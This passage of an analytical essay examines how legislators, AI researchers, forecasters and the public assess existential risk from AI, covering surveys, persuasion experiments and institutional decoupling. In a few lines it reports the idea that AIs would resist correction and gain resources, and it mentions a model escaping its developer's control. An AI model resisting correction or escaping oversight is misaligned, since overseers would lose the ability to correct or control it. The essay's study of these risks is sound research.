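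On 2 December Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal effect, because only the president can make one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since September. He said that a health department would close a restaurant that made its customers ill, yet Congress was allowing AI companies to sell a product that "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" without even basic safeguards. He conceded that his critics might be right, but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Common Dreams, 2026).

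That last argument resembles Sunak's in 2023, but Sunak used it to justify a summit and a research institute, while Sanders wants to stop the technology.

The speech also shows how quickly news about AI becomes exaggerated as people repeat it. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Anthropic actually announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training. A legislator who relied on the Common Dreams account would think that a leading developer had already accepted most of what the bill would require.

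Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, expects existential risk to become an issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda on the first day of the new Congress. These endorsements don't yet oblige any developer to do anything.

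### Statements, and a few small commitments

Three months after Coxon's post, Congress had imposed no new safety duties on AI developers. California enacted a law on independent AI auditors in September, but its legislature finishes passing bills in August in election years, so legislators had voted before Coxon resigned.

The alarm led to some action beyond speeches. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Neither the caucus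 nor Cantwell's framework is binding on anyone.

Congress was capable of some action on AI that autumn. In November, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The two leaders reached this position within weeks, even though the restrictions would be expensive for one of America's largest companies. But many members had been working on chip exports for years and had draft bills ready, whereas senators were still arguing over what a duty of care should mean.

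The comparison suggests that fear of China moves Congress faster than fear of losing control of AI. It doesn't show that members were discounting a risk they had acknowledged, which in the strict sense requires the same people to acknowledge the risk and have the votes to act on it. In September the people who acknowledged the risk mostly lacked the votes, and those who had them, such as Johnson and Trump, had never acknowledged it.

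In January, Jeffries is due to become Speaker, and Sanders will chair a Senate committee that can hold hearings. Passing the ban would still be very difficult. If the Senate keeps its usual 60-vote threshold, Sanders will need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supports him. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. More modest proposals stand a better chance. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

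Democrats could also do some things without Trump or any Republicans. For example, the House can create a select committee on AI by a vote of its own members. In September, most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance. By November, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it because it would take work from their own committees. They may honestly believe that existing committees would do the job better. But a select committee would cost the country almost nothing, and the chairs are the main people who would have to give something up for it.

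## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

Researchers filling in a questionnaire have less reason to perform than legislators and company chiefs, who talk about extinction in front of voters and investors. The most quoted surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish machine-learning papers four times since 2016.

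### The answer depends on the question

For the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. They asked half of the respondents how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They asked a quarter the same question about the next 100 years only, and the remaining quarter how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome.

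In a separate question, respondents imagined machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percentage points among possible long-run effects. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the events that alarmed Congress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10 per cent). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

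| Answers from | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | The same, from human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outdo people at every task | 5% | 9% |
| 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 10% | 18.3% |

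The 2023 figures are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so ruin from loss of control can't be more likely than ruin from AI by any route. But the group that read about control gave the higher estimate, as a similar group had in 2022. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

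Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million. The people who gave the tiny estimates had first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

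In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, although they had presumably met such comparisons before. Her argument is reasonable, but people who expect a disaster are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

Grace concedes that nobody can tell how the 5 per cent divides between literal extinction and disempowerment. In their write-in comments, some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction. Newspapers ignored the distinction in January 2024. They reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

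### How one survey supports two headlines

If nine researchers gave probabilities of catastrophe of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70 per cent, the median, or middle answer, would be 5 per cent. The mean would be 16 per cent, almost exactly as in 2023.

Journalists could accurately summarise the nine experts' answers in very different ways. They could write that most experts think a catastrophe unlikely, since five of the nine say 5 per cent or less and only one considers it more likely than not, or that experts see a serious chance of catastrophe, about one in six on average.

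The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher believes. A minister deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the mean if she trusts all nine researchers equally, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But the two most worried researchers account for 105 of the 144 points, so a minister who thought they were cranks would end up with a much lower mean.

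If the researcher in the middle changes her answer from 5 to 10 per cent, the median doubles but the mean rises only from 16 to 16.6 per cent. Something similar probably happened between the last two editions of the real survey, when the median doubled but the mean rose by about two points. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 per cent for years and then jump to 10 when a small group changes its answers. In the 2024 answers, a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field "can't agree on anything".

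Researchers' estimates of the danger from advanced AI have changed little since 2016. In that year's survey the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent, as Critch and Krueger report. A different team asked researchers a similar question in 2019 and got 2 per cent (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022), and in 2023 the figure was 5 per cent again. Over the same period researchers came to expect machines that outdo people at every task much sooner, with the date by which they gave this an even chance moving from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. Researchers were therefore expressing concern before ministers began to speak in these terms, and their concern did not grow much as such language spread.

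### Did worried people answer more often?

Most of the people AI Impacts invites don't respond, and Grace acknowledges that the group has connections to the AI safety community. If worried researchers were much more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines. This is Grace's best answer to concerns about who chose to take part, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote it. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents got $50, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it.

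This deals with enthusiasts better than with people who find the exercise silly and delete the email. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only twelve out of many thousands did, too few to settle the matter. Two of them objected partly because they expected such research to lead to outcomes such as campaigns to slow AI down. Portfolio also mentions a gap in the opposite direction. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names.

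*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure, though the audience was self-selected.

### How many researchers know the argument?

People may give a low estimate of the risk because they have studied the argument and rejected it, or because they have never encountered it. Severin Field tried to separate these cases in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and concluded that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), only 21 per cent of the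 111 experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to gain resources and resist correction.

They may still have known the idea, since someone can wonder whether a machine would resist being switched off without knowing Bostrom's term for it. Intelligibberish also reports that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety theory. This is equally consistent with ignorance causing complacency and with people reading about the danger because they already find it plausible. Surveys are weaker evidence for both sides if most experts haven't studied the argument, because neither their doubts nor the 5 per cent they give reflects a considered judgement of it.

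Interviews are better than surveys at finding out people's reasons. Vael Gates put the arguments to AI researchers in conversation and recorded their answers, which show where in the reasoning someone stops agreeing. But it's harder to dismiss a subject when talking to an interviewer than when filling in a web form. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, without concentrating on extinction. One of the main disagreements they found was over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a mind. Field's respondents divided in much the same way, into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and the second group took existential risk far more seriously.

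In 2023 Grace's respondents also rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power, on which the argument depends, was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. About 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and many of them apparently also thought there was some chance of disaster.

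### Worries and priorities

Cian O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" represented researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that they sorted the answers largely by hand. Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, Portfolio reports. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

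This is consistent with AI Impacts' results. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still name disinformation as her main worry, because she sees it every day. AI Impacts got a similar ranking by a different method, showing researchers a list of scenarios and asking how much concern each deserved. In 2024, 83 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 46 per cent did so for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Close to half of researchers therefore say the existential scenario deserves serious concern when asked about it, but very few raise it unprompted.

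The London survey has its own weaknesses. Grace, who runs a rival survey, notes that only 4 per cent of the people contacted responded. It is also old, having taken place in the summer of 2024. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that a Cybernews survey in October 2026 found almost 40 per cent of researchers in favour of slowing the most advanced AI, compared with 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Cybernews reached only 103 people, so the difference could easily be chance and does not show that the alarm of September changed many researchers' minds.

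People who specialise in AI risk don't agree on priorities either. In a study led by MIT FutureTech, 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 per cent, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6 per cent (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The same experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody takes further precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). These estimates therefore include events far short of human extinction, such as a cyberattack that killed nobody but caused more than $100 billion in losses.

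### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

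These numbers are much higher than any of the extinction medians because the event is so much smaller. Fifty deaths is roughly the scale at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The forecasts are a good argument for laws of that kind, but they provide little evidence about existential risk, since someone can be nearly certain that a fatal AI accident will happen by 2050 and still consider human extinction absurd.

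The panel's advantage is that the institute can check its short-term forecasts. Forecasters who do badly on questions about next year lose credibility on questions about 2050, although skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to the long term. Forecasts about extinction can't be scored in the same way, because nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out.

### What the public says

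In polls, the public is more alarmed than researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it likely to become too advanced for people to control. But 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which cites the poll, raises the question of how this belief affects people who hold it but carry on with their work.

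Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In each country, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*). On average, about 26 per cent chose "moderate", so around a third chose something stronger. Twelve per cent agreed that humanity would almost certainly be destroyed.

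Someone who tells a pollster that extinction is likely can also say that rents, crime and hospital queues are serious problems. To find out whether extinction is a priority, a pollster has to make people choose. Public First did this to some extent. When it asked people whether to pause AI at its present level or continue for the sake of further benefits, 45 to 51 per cent preferred a pause and 31 to 40 per cent wanted to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others in AI if this made development safer. However, almost half of Donald Trump's voters wanted America to keep its lead even at some risk.

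Support for a ban is also broad. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 72 per cent of Democratic voters and 63 per cent of Republicans backed the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The poll was published the day after Coxon resigned, so it was probably conducted mostly before the resignation. Support for a real policy is better evidence of concern than answers to the question about likelihood, but it doesn't show how much people would give up. Respondents can favour a pause without expecting to lose a job, a pension or a useful chatbot because of it, and they can favour it because of data centres or unemployment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs and power bills long before they heard much about extinction.

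The public's fear of AI doesn't seem to come from expecting more of the technology than experts do. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Only 17 per cent of American adults told Pew in 2025 that AI would have a positive effect on their country over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts.

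### Officials, and what a probability leaves out

The private estimates of ministers, civil servants and legislative staff would matter most, and none of these surveys is a good guide to them. Some experts in the London and MIT studies work in government, though neither team set out to sample officials. CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts on AI's future and found that most think governance is failing, but this is an opinion about officials rather than their own. For legislators, the best evidence is still García Martínez's account of her briefings and a few anonymous remarks to reporters.

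Even a perfect survey of officials would not show whether the probabilities they give affect what they do. Someone who literally believed there was a 5 per cent chance that everyone will die would presumably want drastic measures. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a median probability of 10 per cent for extinction or something similar, yet as many of them wanted faster AI progress as wanted slower. They may not mean the number literally. Axios suggests that researchers can use 10 per cent as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, though outsiders hear it as they would a warning about an aircraft. Or they may mean it literally but expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, or think that slowing down wouldn't help.

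A low estimate is just as hard to turn into policy. One commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to greatly reduce the risk. Another pointed out that forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to regulate AI, in which case their optimism would not be a reason to forgo regulation. AI Impacts didn't specify in its main question whether respondents should assume that anyone intervenes.

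Respondents can also give a respectable answer without holding any belief about the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that putting AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers produced an estimate of about 10 per cent. This was twice the median of the 2023 respondents used for comparison and the same as the median in the 2024 answers. The models had presumably picked up the kind of figure that people give. A busy official who has read a few articles about AI could produce the same number in the same way, without changing how she spends her budget.

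## Experiments on persuasion and on attention to present harms

Surveys measure people's beliefs about AI risk, and experiments can show what changes those beliefs. Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, while campaigners hope that the argument for existential risk will persuade people. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly on volunteers with no power over policy.

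### The distraction claim

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the real threats from AI are existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. They accuse AI companies of publishing pseudoscience that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender repeated the charge in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), and said companies would rather people ignored problems such as environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

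The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* describes two ways that talk of doomsday might do harm. Such talk can encourage governments to see AI as an all-powerful machine and compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

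Critics are worried about the public, about regulators and about whose views are heard. An experiment on newspaper readers can test only the worry about the public.

### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

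Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed some of these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few were bound to look true by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

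| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
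| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction made people care less about present harms, their ratings of immediate harms should fall. The only rating that fell was in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, perhaps because a deepfake seems minor compared with human extinction. That result just missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not replicate it. In every group of the third study, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

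This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants rated each harm separately and could give them all high scores. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks, which forces a choice, but the published analysis of the distraction claim uses the separate ratings. Participants also read just five headlines, once each, which is very different from following three years of news coverage.

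Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. This suggests that they didn't take the existential items quite literally, since someone picturing the death of everyone on Earth would probably rate the impact higher. Hoes interpreted the findings cautiously, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

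### Could ministers and funders still be distracted?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the parts of the claim that concern companies and politicians. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so at least one of them has a stake in the answer. They divide the claim into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

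- It increases hype and investment.
- Executives come to dominate policy debates and use them to recommend self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future systems.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the risks, so their prominence in debates about AI probably comes from money and power rather than talk of existential risk. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model unacceptable and took the feature offline, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted people to look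 only at the future. Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They show gaps in the critics' case more convincingly than they show that no distraction has occurred. For the second point they rely heavily on Grunewald, who found in 2023 that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that ethics organisations were still getting funding. But interest and funding might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril's timeline for AlgorithmWatch, which is evidence for distraction, also doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

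They also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Because of such trade-offs, a result about the public doesn't show what happens in government. A newspaper reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes. But a minister with twenty officials working on AI can't assign all twenty to both subjects, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both.

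The philosopher Huw Price wants institutions to handle both kinds of risk together. But *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) also defends the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A funder who accepts this principle has a reason to move money towards preventing extinction, which, with a fixed budget, leaves less for other work.

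Britain's AI Security Institute funds alignment research but has excluded bias from its work since 2025, which is the kind of division critics fear. The government gave security as its reason, so blaming talk of extinction would require further evidence. Researchers could look for this effect by asking officials to divide a fixed budget after reading different briefings, or by comparing funders' grants before and after May 2023.

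### Four months of paid persuasion

Changing the minds of people who have already thought about AI risk is harder than changing how worried people are by showing them headlines. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

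The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, they instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. In the invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they told participants to expect to work in teams on explanations that would "persuade others to change their views".

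The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. By the end, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent.

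Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other, so the gap must have been about as wide in June as in October. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence impartially. They think participants probably looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

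The first of those observations has another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it outperforms people at most tasks should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain away. They also complicate Dan Hendrycks's account of the 2023 statement, in which outsiders underestimated how many experts were worried, because the worried people in the tournament made the opposite mistake.

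The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. Another commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were unusual from the start, since about 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Less committed experts might have been easier to persuade, or might have started with views closer to those of the superforecasters.

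### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 "AI skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "AI concerned" participants. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

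The two groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, were much further apart than the groups in the tournament. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far towards the other. The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is, but it is a hard test of whether discussion alone brings people's views closer.

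The groups' views were closer on longer timescales. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, discussed the work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, so their disagreement with the concerned group was partly about timing. A minister who heard both groups might find that they agreed the danger was possible but disagreed about whether her government needed to act.

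### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. The experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models beat the forecasts on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

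People worried about extinction could reasonably count this in their favour, because the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger depended partly on slow progress. But superforecasters in the tournament also estimated the risk on the assumption that AI with roughly human-level abilities, or a similarly large effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 then more than quadrupled, to about 1 per cent, still well below the AI experts' 3 per cent. So even superforecasters who had correctly predicted the speed of AI progress would probably have disagreed with the experts about how dangerous it was.

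Benchmark results may never settle the disagreement over AI risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes a finding that the most and least worried forecasters largely agreed on 45 short-term indicators. If both groups expect much the same events by 2030, what happens by then will give neither much reason to change its view.

### Leading with jobs and children

Some people who accept the existential argument think campaigners should talk about other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with harms that people can easily imagine in their own lives, and using the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI risk,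 and the other two work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations; the paper names no funder.

Their new data come from an online test of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times.

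Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly with Donald Trump's voters and the oldest respondents.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it shows that these existential messages motivated people less than the others, not that they motivated no one. It also didn't test whether people would act on a message by signing anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower its average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Better-written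 messages might similarly have raised the score for existential risk, though its poor results across so many groups make this less likely.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own experience. They cite support for all three tendencies from other fields but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of them in the case of AI. They also write that the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll from the same month. Many people may believe the warning and still be more willing to sign a petition about their job.

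Their strategy also depends on concern about problems such as chatbots and suicide leading to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which they hope governments can then apply to catastrophic risks. They support this only with an analogy to environmental policy, which eventually brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. But they acknowledge that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Such limits would not prevent a model from escaping its developer's control.

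If the strategy works, a parliament could pass a strict testing law because its members fear for children, and the law might reduce the risk of extinction even if none of them accepts the argument that AI could cause it.

The message test fits reasonably well with the headline experiments, in which immediate harms also worried people more. Extinction headlines may fail to distract the public partly because they don't affect people very strongly. It is unclear whether the same is true of officials, because neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues specifically recruited them, and the tournament sought out experts and forecasters. ControlAI's briefings suggest that blunt wording can work on legislators, but everyone who signed its statement had seen the word "extinction". The campaigners could test whether the word gains or loses signatures by showing a version without it to a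 randomly chosen half of their next hundred parliamentarians.

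## Sociological explanations and the case that institutions are right to discount

An official can fully accept the extinction argument and still work for an organisation that does nothing about it. Social scientists have several explanations for this, most of them older than the debate about AI. But these explanations can be made to fit almost any conduct in hindsight, so they are useful here only if they predict behaviour we would not expect from people who had examined the argument and found it weak.

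### Policies kept for show

The idea of decoupling comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They argued that modern societies have fixed ideas of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a research unit. An organisation that adopts these things gains legitimacy and money whether or not they help it work. When the official structure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff do the work informally. It also discourages inspection, because an inspector would put the mismatch on record. Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where results are hard to measure. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, and schools play down measures of achievement.

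Decoupling is likely to be common among AI developers, because it is very hard to measure whether a safety policy has prevented human extinction. Developers would then maintain impressive safety policies, ignore them when they become expensive, and keep inspectors out.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a poor example of decoupling. A decoupled company would have kept the pledge on paper and ignored it, but Anthropic deleted it when it became inconvenient and took the criticism. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators permanent access, whereas a decoupled company would avoid inspection.

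Joint promises are a better fit for decoupling, in which an organization's daily work departs from its formal commitments. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments judge their own compliance, and those that signed the White House accord didn't agree on a government-appointed auditor. But without inspections, outsiders can't tell whether the companies' daily work departs from their promises, so they can't confirm decoupling.

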